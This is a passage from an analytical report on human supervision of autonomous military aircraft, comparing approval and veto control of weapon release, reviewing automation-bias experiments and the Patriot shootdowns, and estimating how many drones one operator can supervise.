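An illustrative calculation separates the effect of the operator not responding from the effect of the operator's judgment. Suppose that software proposes *N* = 1,000 targets and that a share *w* = 5% are wrong, which makes 50 wrong targets and 950 right ones. The operator reviews a share *r* = 50% of the targets in time and, among those, rejects a share *c* = 80% of the wrong ones and a share *f* = 10% of the right ones.

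Under approval control, only reviewed and accepted proposals lead to attacks:

*wrong attacks = N w r (1 − c) = 1,000 × 0.05 × 0.5 × 0.2 = 5*

*right attacks = N (1 − w) r (1 − f) = 1,000 × 0.95 × 0.5 × 0.9 ≈ 428*.

Under veto control, every proposal leads to an attack unless the operator reviews and rejects it:

*wrong attacks = N w (1 − r c) = 1,000 × 0.05 × 0.6 = 30*

*right attacks = N (1 − w)(1 − r f) = 1,000 × 0.95 × 0.95 ≈ 903*.

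| Arrangement | Wrong attacks | Right attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Approval, half reviewed in time | 5 | 428 |
| Veto, half reviewed in time | 30 | 903 |
| Approval or veto, all reviewed in time | 10 | 855 |
| Approval or veto, all reviewed, but the operator catches only 20% of wrong targets and rejects 2% of right ones | 40 | 931 |
| No operator | 50 | 950 |

If the operator reviews every proposal in time, approval and veto give identical results. They differ only on the 500 proposals that nobody reviewed, of which 25 were wrong and 475 were right. Approval control blocks all 500, while veto control allows them all.

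Whether that is a good bargain depends on how much worse a wrong attack is than a missed one. Veto control adds 19 right attacks for each wrong one, so it comes out ahead only if a wrong attack is less than 19 times as bad as missing a right target. In general, the break-even ratio is

*(1 − w) ÷ w*,

where *w* is now the share of wrong targets among the unreviewed proposals. The operator's skill does not appear in this formula, because the operator never saw those proposals. A commander who thinks that killing a family by mistake is 100 times as bad as letting a truck escape should choose approval unless fewer than about one in 100 of the unreviewed proposals are wrong. If the alternative to firing is losing a tanker and its crew, the same commander may accept a much higher error rate.

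The calculation assumes that the operator reviews a random half of the proposals. But software may make more mistakes in a confused fight, when the operator also has less time to check. If 40 of the 50 wrong targets fell in the unreviewed half, veto control would produce 42 wrong attacks instead of 30, and the break-even ratio would drop from 19 to 11.5. A display that put the most doubtful proposals at the top of the list could have the opposite effect.

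The fourth row of the table represents the view that either arrangement can provide little real control. An operator who answers all 1,000 requests but hardly examines them permits 40 wrong attacks, which is nearly as many as with no operator and more than the 30 permitted under veto control by a careful operator who reaches only half the proposals. An official who says that a human approved every strike therefore omits the most important number, which is how often that human would have caught a mistake.

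### A time budget

How many proposals the operator can review depends on the time available. The condition for a timely veto in the first section counted the link delay each way (*d₁* and *d₂*) and the operator's response time (*t*). A full budget adds the *p* seconds that the software needs to prepare its proposal and the *q* seconds that the proposal waits behind earlier requests. If *B* is the number of seconds between detecting a target and the last moment when a decision can still take effect, the operator's decision counts only if

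*p + d₁ + q + t + d₂ < B*.

Suppose a hostile missile approaches at 1,000 metres per second. The aircraft detects it at 40 km and has to fire before the missile comes within 10 km, so it has 30 seconds. If the software takes three seconds, the link takes one second each way and the operator needs 10 seconds, the operator's answer reaches the aircraft after 15 seconds, with 15 seconds to spare.

If several missiles arrive together, the operator must review the requests one at a time. The second answer takes effect after 25 seconds, but the third would take 35 and come too late. In an attack by eight missiles, the operator can therefore review only two, or 25%. Under approval control the aircraft does nothing about the other six, while under veto control it fires at them without review. An operator who needs 10 seconds per request can handle six a minute. If seven arrive every minute during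 a longer fight, the queue grows by one each minute, and soon every answer is late.

An enemy who knows the default can exploit it. Under approval control, the enemy could send cheap decoys to fill the queue and delay the request to fire on the real missile. Under veto control, the enemy could try to make friendly or civilian aircraft look hostile so that the defender fires on them.

Designers could clear the queue with a button that approves all the requests together. The operator would probably catch far fewer of the wrong targets, because ten seconds spent on eight targets is little more than a second for each. The system would still nominally have human review of every request. Speeding up approval in this way can move a system from the third row of the table to the fourth.

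Time matters much less when the target is a bridge or a parked aircraft, because a person can take an hour to decide and lose little. Approval and veto should then give nearly the same result as long as the link works, and approval is clearly the better choice because it is safer if the link fails.

### Experiments that compared approval with veto

In 2002, Ruff, Narayanan and Draper compared manual control, approval control and veto control in a simulation in which operators managed up to four uninhabited aircraft, and studied the effect of less reliable automation. Cummings and colleagues, summarising this study and a 2004 follow-up, report that approval control produced the best performance scores, the best ratings of situation awareness and the most trust. When the automation became less reliable, trust fell as the number of aircraft rose, but it fell less if the operator took an active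 part in planning and carrying out decisions. Reynolds adds that in the 2004 study veto control led to a higher workload and worse performance, which contradicts the usual assumption that it saves the operator work.

Reynolds expected approval control to improve accuracy and situation awareness, and veto control to save time and effort. He had 24 university students, eight each from pilot training, air traffic control and human factors, supervise a simulated aircraft that photographed 15 places on its route. Software marked vehicles as threats and was right 80% of the time. Under approval control, the software did not proceed until the student accepted or rejected its choice. Under veto control, it proceeded after 15 seconds unless the student intervened or pressed a hold button, which restarted the countdown. The students also had to respond to intruding aircraft and a warning light. Reynolds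 found no significant differences between the two types of control in performance, workload or situation awareness.

With only 24 students, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate difference between approval and veto. The task may also have been too easy for a difference to appear. If the students dealt with nearly every picture within 15 seconds, the software seldom had to act because they had not responded, and by the calculation above, approval and veto should then give similar results.

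Approval control probably scored higher in Ruff's experiments for a different reason. An operator who has to approve each step knows what the aircraft is about to do, whereas one who only watches can lose track. The experiments involved no more than four aircraft and do not establish that this advantage remains when requests arrive faster than a person can answer them.

### Approving without noticing the problem

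Olson and Wuennenberg used "informed consent" to mean approval by someone who has enough information and time to judge a proposal, and warned that it may be hard to achieve under time pressure. *Management by consent in human-machine systems* (Olson and Sarter, 2001) tested this with 30 pilots of the Boeing 757 airliner. Each pilot flew eight simulated descents while responding to instructions from air traffic control. Every descent contained a conflict, in which either the instruction had incompatible goals or the aircraft's automation would carry out a sensible instruction in the wrong way.

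The pilots often missed the conflict, especially when they had little time, and so let the automation proceed. They did worst when the problem lay in how the automation would carry out the instruction, and were most likely to miss it when the automation did more than they expected. The operator of a weapon system might similarly approve an attack on a vehicle without noticing that the software would also fire a second missile at a nearby building.

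*Supporting Coordination in Widely Distributed Cognitive Systems* (Olson, 1999), a dissertation on the same kinds of conflict, found that both high trust in air traffic control and low trust in the automation made pilots worse at detection. Telling operators to be sceptical is therefore not enough.

*Identifying and Mitigating the Risks of Cockpit Automation* (Olson, 2001) explains that pilots in highly automated cockpits overlook unexpected actions because they tend to check the readings that would confirm what they expect, rather than scan all the instruments. For example, when a pilot enters a different landing runway, some flight computers delete the altitude limits stored for the approach. Pilots do not expect this, so they often do not look for it. In one simulator study that Olson cites, nearly a quarter of the pilots who opened the right page still missed the error because the page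 was cluttered with similar-looking numbers. An operator deciding whether to approve a weapon release may likewise miss evidence shown on the approval screen.

### Automation bias

These pilots missed what the machine was going to do. Automation bias is a related but different problem, in which a person accepts a machine's recommendation without checking it enough. A sign of it appeared in a 2006 study by Dunlap and colleagues, in which operators had approval control throughout and could accept or reject plans proposed by simulated armed aircraft, or submit their own. Cummings and colleagues report that operators fell into "automatically accepting the usually correct proposals", and that the aircraft attacked more non-targets at higher levels of automation.

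In about 2004, Cummings and Guerlain tested a simpler kind of advice for the Tactical Tomahawk. They asked 64 engineering students to choose which of several missiles in flight to redirect to a new target. The students had trained for about an hour and a half and passed a qualifying quiz, which six others failed. Each student chose once using a printed table of missiles and targets, and once using a table that also included the computer's ranking of three suitable missiles. For half the students, the computer's top choice was wrong because its algorithm did not use an intelligence report.

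The ranking made the students significantly faster but not significantly more accurate. Students given a wrong recommendation made more errors than those given a correct one, a difference that would arise by chance about one time in 40 if the quality of the advice did not matter. This is suggestive but not conclusive, because the students given the wrong recommendation also had an extra report to consider, which may have made their problem harder. Cummings and Guerlain cautioned that the test did not establish cause and effect.

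They decided to let the software find the missiles that could reach the target, but not recommend one. This leaves the tedious search to the computer and requires the person to weigh the options. They also cited Sarter and Schroeder's 2001 study of pilots dealing with ice on their aircraft. Pilots given correct advice did better than those given none, but those given wrong advice did worse. Sarter and Schroeder concluded that designers should have an aid present information rather than tell the pilot what to do, unless the aid is perfectly reliable.

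Following that advice would slow operators down, because no aid is perfectly reliable and people take longer to decide without a recommendation. In the 30-second example above, an operator who needed 15 seconds instead of 10 could review only one missile in time. Removing recommendations makes most sense when the operator has minutes to spare.

### Random advice in a simulated drone strike

*Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024) tested how far people would follow an adviser that knew nothing. In the first experiment, 135 people each judged 12 possible targets. For each target, they saw eight aerial pictures for about two-thirds of a second each, half marked with an enemy symbol and half with a civilian one. One picture then reappeared without its symbol, and participants had to remember which symbol it had carried. The adviser,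 a humanlike robot, gave its opinion, and participants could change their answer before deciding whether to fire a missile.

The robot agreed or disagreed with participants at random. They kept their answer 98.8% of the time when it agreed and reversed it 58.3% of the time when it disagreed. Their first answers were right 72.1% of the time, but accuracy fell to 53.8%, little better than chance, after the robot disagreed.

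The participants did not abandon their own judgment entirely. If they had reversed right and wrong answers equally often, their accuracy after disagreement would have been

*0.721 × 0.417 + 0.279 × 0.583 ≈ 46%*.

They did better than that because they were more likely to reverse a wrong answer. They were also more reluctant to change "civilian" to "enemy" than the other way round. Those who changed their answers had been less confident to begin with, and were no more confident afterwards.

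Some deference would have been reasonable if the robot had been accurate. Suppose a person is right 72% of the time and thinks the robot is equally accurate but makes different mistakes. They should expect to be wrong in half of their disagreements with it. If they think the robot is right 90% of the time, they should expect to be wrong in 78% of them. The participants were wrong to credit the robot with a skill it had never demonstrated. Those who rated it as more intelligent were more likely to give way, even though the robot had warned them that it could be wrong and that the decision was theirs.

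UC Merced's *Study*, the university's account of the research, explains that nobody told the participants whether their answers were right, so they had no way of discovering their mistake. Carelessness is an unlikely explanation, because the researchers had shown them pictures of civilians, including children, and of the destruction after a drone strike, and participants said in later surveys that they had taken the task seriously.

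A second experiment, with 423 people according to the Houston Herald, used on-screen robots that varied in how human they looked. Participants trusted the most humanlike robot slightly more than the least humanlike, but in both experiments people reversed most of the decisions the robot disagreed with.

### Who is most likely to defer

People sometimes distrust machines rather than trusting them too much. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) contrasts research on automation bias with research on algorithm aversion, in which people become warier of algorithms as the stakes rise. The study gave 9,000 adults in nine countries an identification task set in a national-security context. Respondents with the least experience of AI were slightly more likely to distrust it. Automation bias appeared among those with a little knowledge, then levelled off among those with the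 most. The results also depended on the difficulty of the task, respondents' general trust in AI, and whether the researchers described the human or AI adviser as highly competent.

This suggests that a short introductory course could make operators worse by removing their caution before they know where the system fails. But the researchers compared people who already differed in their knowledge of AI and did not train anyone. People who seek out such knowledge may differ from others in many ways, so the result is a reason to test a training course before relying on it.

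Attitudes may matter as well as knowledge. Lancaster University's *Why relying on AI may lead to poor decision making* describes a study in which people judged whether faces were real or synthetic, with guidance from either AI or humans. Those with a positive view of AI appeared more likely to be misled by it. Judging faces is very different from choosing targets, but the result is consistent with Holbrook's finding that people who thought more highly of the robot followed it more often.

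### How far the laboratory carries over to combat

None of these experiments can show how often operators would make errors in combat. Holbrook and colleagues said that their task was not meant to model how armed forces identify targets. Real operators have training, often work in a team and can usually look at a target for longer than two-thirds of a second. They may also have seen the system fail in exercises, which would give them a better idea of when to doubt it.

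Other differences could make the problem worse in combat. Operators may be tired, afraid or under pressure from a commander to fire. An experienced operator may also have seen the software give hundreds of correct answers. The aids in these experiments were wrong often enough for an alert person to become suspicious, whereas a good military system might be wrong once in 500 proposals. An operator who dealt with 10 proposals a day would go about seven weeks between errors, and could easily stop looking for them.

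Training reduces some of these problems but does not remove them. The Boeing 757 pilots in Olson and Sarter's study were trained on their aircraft and still missed conflicts. *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, a report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), compares Airbus and Boeing cockpits and concludes that interfaces contribute to automation bias even among highly trained users.

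The experiments therefore show that people can approve many wrong proposals even when they are trying to judge correctly, but not how often a particular crew would do so with a particular system. The 80% catch rate in the calculation is a guess. To measure it, armed forces would have to plant wrong targets among the right ones in realistic exercises.

### The Patriot shootdowns

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, the US Army's Patriot air-defence system shot down a British Tornado and an American F/A-18, killing three people. Its operators had 15 seconds to veto a launch, but they did not use the veto. According to Cummings and colleagues, the displays were confusing and often wrong, and the operators admitted that they lacked training in a very complex system.

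Cummings and colleagues interpret this as automation bias, and the failure to object is consistent with that. But an operator can also stay silent because 15 seconds is too short to make sense of a confusing display, or because the display makes a friendly aircraft look like a threat. Their account does not describe the two shootdowns separately, so it does not show how much each cause contributed.

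It is also unclear whether approval control would have saved the aircraft. If the operators were still trying to understand the display when time ran out, the missiles would not have launched. But if they believed the computer, they would have approved the shots. The display and the lack of training would have impaired a decision to approve as much as a decision to veto.

Even a good classifier can be dangerous when friendly flights far outnumber hostile missiles. Suppose a battery tracks 5,000 friendly flights and five hostile missiles in a week. If it recognises all five missiles but mistakes one friendly flight in 1,000 for a missile, it will propose ten engagements, half of them against friendly aircraft. The break-even figure then falls from 19 to one, so veto control makes sense for unreviewed proposals only if letting a missile through is at least as bad as shooting down a friendly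 aircraft.

Patriot's errors weaken Ramos's concession about the air, which he calls "low-clutter, structured, and predictable" and where he thinks sensors can easily tell objects apart. The air may be easier than a city street, but the errors occurred there, and a friendly aircraft and a threat can both appear to the operator as symbols on a screen.

Patriot is a ground-based system, so its lessons apply only in part to uninhabited aircraft. Its crew do not lose time to a satellite link. A Patriot battery can't dodge, and it often defends a place that can't move either. An aircraft may be able to gain time by turning away from a doubtful threat, which makes holding fire less risky for the aircraft but not for a slow tanker it is protecting.

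### Matching the arrangement to the attack

Commanders can choose between approval and veto separately for each kind of attack, according to how long the aircraft can wait for an answer and the consequences of holding fire. The following choices are judgments based on the arguments above, not experimental findings.

| Attack | Time for an answer | Cost of holding fire | More sensible default |
|---|---|---|---|
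| Bridge, bunker or other fixed target | Minutes to hours | Delay | Approval |
| Vehicle or person where civilians may be present | Seconds to minutes | The target may escape | Approval |
| Enemy aircraft at long range | Tens of seconds to minutes | The enemy may fire first | Approval of a named target, valid for a short time |
| Missile approaching the aircraft or others it protects | Seconds | Loss of the aircraft or of lives | Veto, within a limited area and period |

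The third row is the most contested and probably the most important for the CCA. The U.S. Air Force has kept a human in charge of weapon release throughout testing, but the live shots so far have not shown whether a pilot in a crowded air battle could answer every request in time. A pilot could approve attacks on several enemy aircraft before the fight begins, which is a form of the prior control discussed in the last section. This approval should lapse after a short period or if the software loses track of the target.

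Designers can also let an operator delay a proposal without vetoing it. In Reynolds's simulator, an operator who was unsure could press a hold button to restart the 15-second countdown. This helps only an operator who has noticed the proposal, and it uses up time that the aircraft may not have. If a missile is ten seconds away, it would arrive before the new countdown ended, so holding would have the same effect as a veto.

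Mixed defaults add a danger, because the operator has to know which one applies. Suppose an aircraft needs approval to attack other aircraft but may fire on incoming missiles unless the operator objects. If its software mistakes a friendly jet for a missile, it will fire on the jet unless the operator objects, when it should have waited for approval. The display should therefore show what will happen if the operator does nothing, and designers should require much stronger evidence before the software can classify something as a target it may attack without approval.

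## How many aircraft one operator can supervise

An operator who supervises several aircraft can solve only one difficult problem at a time, so the other aircraft must operate without help until the operator is free. How many aircraft one person can supervise therefore depends on how long each can go without attention and how much of the operator's time it takes when it needs attention. Engineers combine these two times in an estimate called fan-out.

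### The fan-out formula

Neglect time (*NT*) is how long an aircraft performs acceptably without attention. Interaction time (*IT*) is how long the operator then takes to bring it back to an acceptable standard. Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, start from the share of an operator's time that one robot takes up, which is *IT ÷ (NT + IT)*. Fan-out is the number of robots that would fill the operator's time completely:

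*FO = (NT + IT) ÷ IT = NT ÷ IT + 1*.

If an aircraft can fly alone for 120 seconds and then needs 30 seconds of attention, it takes up 30 of every 150 seconds, or a fifth of the operator's time. One operator can therefore supervise five aircraft (a fan-out of five), attending to one while the other four fly alone.

That operator is busy all the time. *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs* (Cummings and Mitchell, 2008) cites several studies in which performance dropped significantly once operators were busy more than 70% of the time. Applying that limit to the example reduces five aircraft to 3.5, which rounds down to three.

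Cummings and Mitchell also point out that an aircraft in trouble often has to wait. The operator may be busy with another aircraft, may not have noticed the problem, or may need time to remember what this aircraft was doing. If these delays add *WT* seconds to each intervention, the estimate becomes

*FO = NT ÷ (IT + WT) + 1*.

Adding 20 seconds to the example gives 120 ÷ 50 + 1 = 3.4.

The delays also affect which improvements are worth making. In the original formula, doubling the neglect time or halving the interaction time would raise fan-out from five to nine. With a fixed delay of 20 seconds, doubling the neglect time gives 5.8 but halving the interaction time gives only 4.4, because a quicker control panel does not shorten the time an operator takes to notice a problem.

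Designers can also raise fan-out without any useful result. Olsen and Goodrich note that a slower robot takes longer to reach its next obstacle, so the operator can neglect it for longer even though it gets less done. Greater autonomy can be counterproductive if the robot works alone for longer but needs much more elaborate instructions. An operator who does not trust a robot will check on it long before its neglect time runs out.

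### What the formula leaves out

The formula uses averages, but aircraft often need help at the same time. If a new enemy radar threatens all five aircraft in the example at once, the last one waits 120 seconds while the operator deals with the other four. The delay also grows with the number of aircraft, so planners cannot assume that a 20-second delay measured with three aircraft will hold for eight.

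Aircraft may also have tasks that take different amounts of the operator's time. Suppose three aircraft are patrolling and each takes a fifth of the operator's time, while a fourth is inspecting a possible target and takes half. Together they need 110% of the operator's time, although the same operator could supervise five aircraft on patrol. Cummings and Mitchell built their version for identical aircraft working independently, but when one aircraft marks a target with a laser for another's weapon, the operator has to think about both at once.

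The formula does not include how much harm an error would do either. Someone has to decide what counts as acceptable performance, and a delay that only spoils a photograph for one aircraft may let another cross a border. Performance can also look acceptable when it is not. Olsen and Goodrich give the example of a robot that is quickly getting closer to its goal but heading into a dead end. An aircraft may follow a vehicle perfectly when it is the wrong vehicle, and the display will show no sign that the operator should intervene.

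Olsen and Goodrich add that each robot takes more effort to manage as the number of robots grows, partly because the operator has to remember what each one is doing. Cummings and Mitchell therefore describe their result as an upper limit rather than a prediction. Researchers are still revising the formula. In *Fan-Out Revisited* (2025), Perkins, Johnson and colleagues propose a model that they report is more accurate than earlier ones, which commonly rely on neglect time.

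### What the simulator experiments found

Cummings and Mitchell studied these delays in a simulator in which one operator supervised four armed aircraft attacking air defences. The aircraft took off with routes and targets already loaded. The operator changed the plan when threats appeared or moved, and sometimes armed and fired the weapons by hand within a fixed period. An operator who was falling behind could ask to postpone an attack, and was more likely to get permission by asking early.

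Including the delays reduced the predicted capacity by up to 67%, mainly because operators did not realise that an aircraft needed them. A 67% reduction would cut the fan-out in the example from five to less than two. Veto control should have shortened the queue and the interactions, but including the delays still reduced its predicted capacity by 36%. Automating an operator's tasks does not necessarily help the operator notice problems sooner.

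In *Automation Architecture for Single Operator, Multiple UAV Command and Control*, Cummings and colleagues compared the largest number of vehicles that operators had controlled effectively in earlier simulations. Software handled basic flight control in every simulation. The researchers estimated the other levels of automation afterwards, from studies designed for different purposes.

| Simulated task | Navigation | Mission decisions | Most vehicles |
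|---|---|---|---|
| Small reconnaissance aircraft, no extra aids | Manual | Manual | 1 |
| The same, with an autopilot | Approval | Manual | 2 |
| The same, with automatic alerts | Manual | Approval | 2 |
| Group of uninhabited aircraft | Approval or veto | Approval | 4 |
| Armed aircraft that propose plans | Approval | Approval | 4 |
| Armed aircraft attacking air defences | Approval | Choice of options, or approval | 5 |
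| Munitions that search an area | Automatic | Approval or veto | 8 |
| Tomahawk missiles | Automatic | Approval | 12 |
| Air traffic control | Veto | Not applicable | 11 |

Cummings and colleagues found that one operator could supervise four or five vehicles under approval control, and between eight and 12 only when either navigation or mission decisions were under veto control. The operators with 12 missiles still approved the mission decisions, while the software handled navigation without them. The table therefore gives some reason to think that automating navigation can raise capacity while people keep control of the attack.

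The comparison is rough. Missiles and munitions fly fast and do not return, which leaves the operator little time or fuel to do more than assign a goal. Most of the studies relied on expert observers to judge whether performance was acceptable. The experiment in the fourth row used at most four uninhabited aircraft, so its operators may have been able to supervise more. In the study of armed aircraft that proposed plans, the researchers tried four, six and eight aircraft and settled on four for their final design.

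In other work, Cummings's group judged performance by fuel use, missed targets and delays, and predicted that it would be best when one operator supervised two to four armed aircraft and significantly worse beyond about five. Operators performed well when little was happening, whatever decision aids they had, but their performance fell under a high workload. A limit based on a quiet patrol would therefore be too high for combat.

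Of the aircraft simulations in the table, only the one on air traffic control used a mixed fleet. None reproduced the wider team that an operator normally works in, whose members can share the work but also interrupt the operator.

### One person and about 100 robots

The best-known evidence for much larger numbers comes from OFFSET, a programme run by DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency. Adams, Hamell and Walker (2023) conclude in *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?* that one person can. They studied two "swarm commanders" during the programme's final exercise in November 2021, in a mock town at Fort Campbell, a US Army base.

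The swarm consisted of small wheeled robots and multi-rotor drones costing between about $750 and $3,900 each, sometimes with simulated vehicles added. It had to search the town, gather intelligence, deal with mock enemies and bombs, and find and secure an important target. A commander wearing a virtual-reality headset saw the town as a model on a table. The team wrote a mission plan in advance, and the commander started each phase and added orders such as surveying a particular building. Software usually chose which vehicles carried out each order, and the vehicles planned their own routes.

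The researchers estimated the commander's workload every five seconds from heart rate, breathing, posture, voice and background noise, and counted 60 or more on a 100-point scale as overload. They also asked the commander to rate workload, stress and fatigue about every ten minutes. Over 12 shifts they obtained 12,181 usable estimates, of which 377, or about 3%, showed overload.

The number of vehicles was a poor guide to when overload occurred:

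| Shift in November 2021 | Vehicles available | Estimates showing overload |
|---|---|---|
| 11th, mid-afternoon, indoors | 26 simulated | 9.5% |
| 14th, morning | About 90 real, plus simulated ones | 0.5% |
| 16th, morning, with official visitors | 91 real, later joined by 30 simulated | 7.7% |
| 17th, midday, with radio faults | From 30 to 125, changing during the shift | 6.1% |
| 18th, afternoon, with two commanders | 140 real and 50 simulated | None for the one commander measured |

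The same person commanded the shifts on the 11th and the 14th, but showed overload far more often with 26 simulated vehicles than with about 90 real ones. The comparison is imperfect, because the researchers had no voice recordings on the 11th and used values from a model instead. Still, the result is hard to reconcile with the idea that workload simply rises with each added vehicle.

The longest overload lasted four minutes and 15 seconds, on the 17th, when the radio network kept failing while the commander was trying to command 30 simulated vehicles. In another shift, the reported positions were at least half a minute out of date, and a commander recalled that "we were flying blind." Communications faults can therefore overload an operator when the operator knows least about the aircraft.

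Both commanders found choosing vehicles one by one hard work. In an early shift with real and simulated vehicles, safety staff were near the real drones, but the software assigned both kinds without distinguishing between them. One commander had to pick out the simulated ones by hand, knowing that a mistake could endanger the staff, and described feeling "red lined". Supervising a swarm was manageable when any suitable vehicle would do, but much harder when the commander had to get each choice right.

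### Why 100 robots is not a fan-out of 100

The commanders mostly supervised groups of vehicles. On the 16th, the opening plan contained eight orders, each covering several vehicles. The team deployed 74 different real vehicles in the first 35 minutes. If each order counts as one item needing attention, the commander began with eight, which is within the range of the simulator studies. In Oregon State University's *One Person Can Supervise a Swarm of 100+ Robots, Study Finds*, Adams compares the commander to a quarterback who selects a play and makes minor adjustments.

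The university reports that the project deployed up to 250 vehicles at once. In the final exercise, the biggest shift had 190 vehicles available, 50 of them simulated. Its two commanders divided the area between them and deployed 110. On the 16th, after the visitors had left, one commander deployed 103 different vehicles, but not all at once. Some of these were simulated.

Other team members supported the commander by watching for safety hazards, changing batteries and relaying instructions. They did not supervise the swarm, but an armed force would have to include their equivalents when counting the staff it needs.

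Adams and colleagues report several weaknesses in their measurements. Both commanders had helped develop the system and used its interface for three to eight hours a week. The headset left no room for an eye tracker, so the researchers estimated visual workload from a model of one person supervising one aircraft. The noise meter failed in every shift, and stress seems to have inflated the estimates of physical work. The 3% figure is therefore approximate, and newly trained operators might well find the work harder.

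The most important simplification for military use was in recognising targets. Printed square codes represented civilians, enemies and bombs, and once a camera had read a code correctly, the software looked up its meaning. The commander did not have to decide whether a blurred figure was carrying a rifle or a shovel. Adams and colleagues expect that more recognition errors could increase the workload. The team had tried live video in earlier exercises and found it of little use outdoors, because the pictures were poor, bandwidth was limited and vehicles often lost contact.

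Mistakes also had few lasting consequences. Mock enemies disabled many vehicles, but a "medic" could put them back into action. OFFSET is good evidence that one trained person can direct the movements of about 100 small robots by giving orders to groups, but it provides almost no evidence about how many decisions on using lethal force one person can make well.

### From the simulator to the fighter cockpit

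The numbers reported from CCA flight tests are much smaller. The F-22 pilot in the October 2026 demonstration directed a single YFQ-44A, according to ExecutiveGov, and the combat tasks were simulated. Defense Daily's *Hivemind Enabled Drone Teaming for USAF CCA Last Month, Shield AI Says* quotes Shield AI, which supplied the mission software, as saying that within three weeks several CCAs also flew in formation and practised air-combat tactics together beyond visual range.

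The company describes these as separate tests, so together they do not show that a fighter pilot can command several CCAs in combat. Aircraft that coordinate with one another could reduce the pilot's work by letting one order cover the whole group, as in OFFSET. But the pilot would still need to understand what the group was doing, and a formation flight alone provides little evidence of whether the pilot could.

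Cummings and colleagues mentioned in 2007 that the British company QinetiQ had recently demonstrated an operator aboard a fast jet controlling several uninhabited aircraft that organised themselves. The difficult part now is doing this in combat, with combat aircraft, while the operator also flies a fighter.

Proposals from officials and companies range from three to eight CCAs per crewed fighter, according to *Pilots 'Risk Drowning In Data' When Controlling Future CCA Drones* (Trevithick, 2026). It is unclear how many the Air Force now expects one person to manage at once. These ratios also don't show how many aircraft one operator can supervise, since a force could send eight CCAs with each fighter and have someone on the ground or in another aircraft supervise four of them.

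The fan-out formula can show what these ratios would require. Suppose flying and fighting in the F-22 takes 60% of the pilot's time, and each intervention with a CCA takes 30 seconds. The pilot then has 40% of their time for all the CCAs, before allowing for any delays.

| CCAs and how the pilot directs them | Time each aircraft or group must manage alone |
|---|---|
| Three, one by one | 195 seconds |
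| Eight, one by one | 570 seconds |
| Eight, in two groups of four | 120 seconds per group |

At 900 km/h, an aircraft covers more than 140 km in 570 seconds. Having one pilot supervise eight aircraft therefore seems plausible only if the pilot can direct them in groups or they can go a long time without help. Both conditions are easier to meet on the way to combat than during it.

Lieutenant General Luke Cropsey, a senior officer in the Air Force's acquisition office, raised the same concern at a simulation and training conference in December 2026. He warned that "we risk drowning people in the data once we get it all connected", and said that cognitive load was already overwhelming operators. He proposed hiding the complexity, as a telephone does, and giving the pilot decisions that are largely intuitive.

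Cropsey's warning is an informed judgment rather than a measurement, but it fits the experiments. His remedy suits flight supervision better than weapon decisions. A simple display can help a pilot find a CCA that is off course more quickly. When the pilot is deciding on a proposed attack, a display that hides the doubtful evidence may also save time, but only by making a wrong proposal easier to approve.

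### Separate limits for flight and weapons

Designers should set separate limits on the number of aircraft an operator may supervise in flight and the number of weapon decisions that may be pending at once. Fan-out suits the limit on aircraft because, as the first section explained, a late correction to an aircraft's flight is still useful, while a late weapon decision is not.

The time budget from the last section sets the second limit. If several decisions arrive together, each takes 20 seconds, and all are due within 60 seconds, an operator can complete at most three, however many aircraft they supervise.

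Average workload can hide this limit. Suppose each of eight CCAs requests one weapon decision every ten minutes. At 20 seconds each, the requests take only 27% of the pilot's time. But aircraft in the same formation tend to detect the same enemies, so all eight requests may arrive within a few seconds. The pilot can then answer only three in time.

A pilot who spends 60 seconds on three weapon decisions is not supervising flight during that time, so every CCA must be able to fly unsupervised for at least that long. Better flight automation can therefore protect the time a person needs to judge an attack, but it does not increase the number of attacks that person can judge.

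A workable rule for a particular mission might let a pilot supervise eight CCAs in flight but allow no more than three to have weapon requests pending. The others could hold fire, move away or send their requests to another authorised person. Commanders may object that this leaves missiles unused when they need them most, but they could approve some named targets before the fight or give several of the aircraft sensors or jammers instead of missiles. If they still need more than three decisions a minute, they have to add another person to make them or accept attacks that nobody has checked.

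## Keeping the supervisor able to step in

Any limit on how many aircraft one operator supervises assumes that the operator will notice trouble and know what to do. Both get harder the longer the automation works well, because the operator has little to respond to, loses track of what the aircraft are doing and falls out of practice.

### Why watching is harder than doing

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) makes the classic argument that designers automate the tasks they know how to automate and leave the operator with the rest. Usually that means watching a system that seldom fails and taking over when it does. By then something is already wrong, so the operator needs more skill than usual but has had less practice than someone who controls the process every day. The paper is about industrial plants, with some examples from the flight deck.

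Experienced operators can move a process smoothly to a new setting with few actions, while beginners make it swing back and forth around the target. Bainbridge argued that skill in judging the timing and strength of corrections deteriorates without use, so an expert who has only monitored for a long time may perform like a beginner. A delayed data link makes this worse because overly strong corrections can then make the swings grow.

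Operators also need an up-to-date picture of the process. Bainbridge noted that manual operators might come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes early to get a feel for what the plant was doing. A supervisor who must act within seconds can only use what they already know.

Lisanne Bainbridge wrote in "Ironies of Automation" (1983) that even a highly motivated person cannot keep watching a display on which very little happens for more than about half an hour. Designers therefore add alarms, but someone then has to notice when an alarm stops working. Making operators keep a log does not solve the problem, because people can write down numbers without taking them in.

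Automation can also hide a fault by compensating for it. *Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problems and the Use of Intermediate Levels of Automation* (Kaber and Endsley, 1997) describes a Boeing 747 whose autopilot made up for a gradually failing engine. The crew did not notice anything wrong until the autopilot could no longer compensate, and the aircraft fell thousands of feet before they recovered it. A NASA presentation lists three ways a takeover can fail: the person does not notice the problem, does not understand it, or has lost the skill to correct it. It illustrates the first with what appears to be the same incident.

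Researchers disagree about why attention fades. *Vigilance and Automation* (Wohleber et al., 2019) contrasts two explanations. Hancock blames dull laboratory displays that leave people bored and powerless, while Warm thinks monitoring itself is the problem, however good the display. A better control station could solve much of the problem if Hancock is right, but if Warm is right, designers have to give the operator something to do.

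### Reliable automation and unready supervisors

Mica Endsley calls a related problem the "automation conundrum". According to *A Model of Human Autonomy Interaction* (Endsley, 2018), as automation covers more tasks and becomes more reliable, its supervisors become less likely to know what they need to know and to be able to take over. This generalisation draws on decades of research, not a single experiment.

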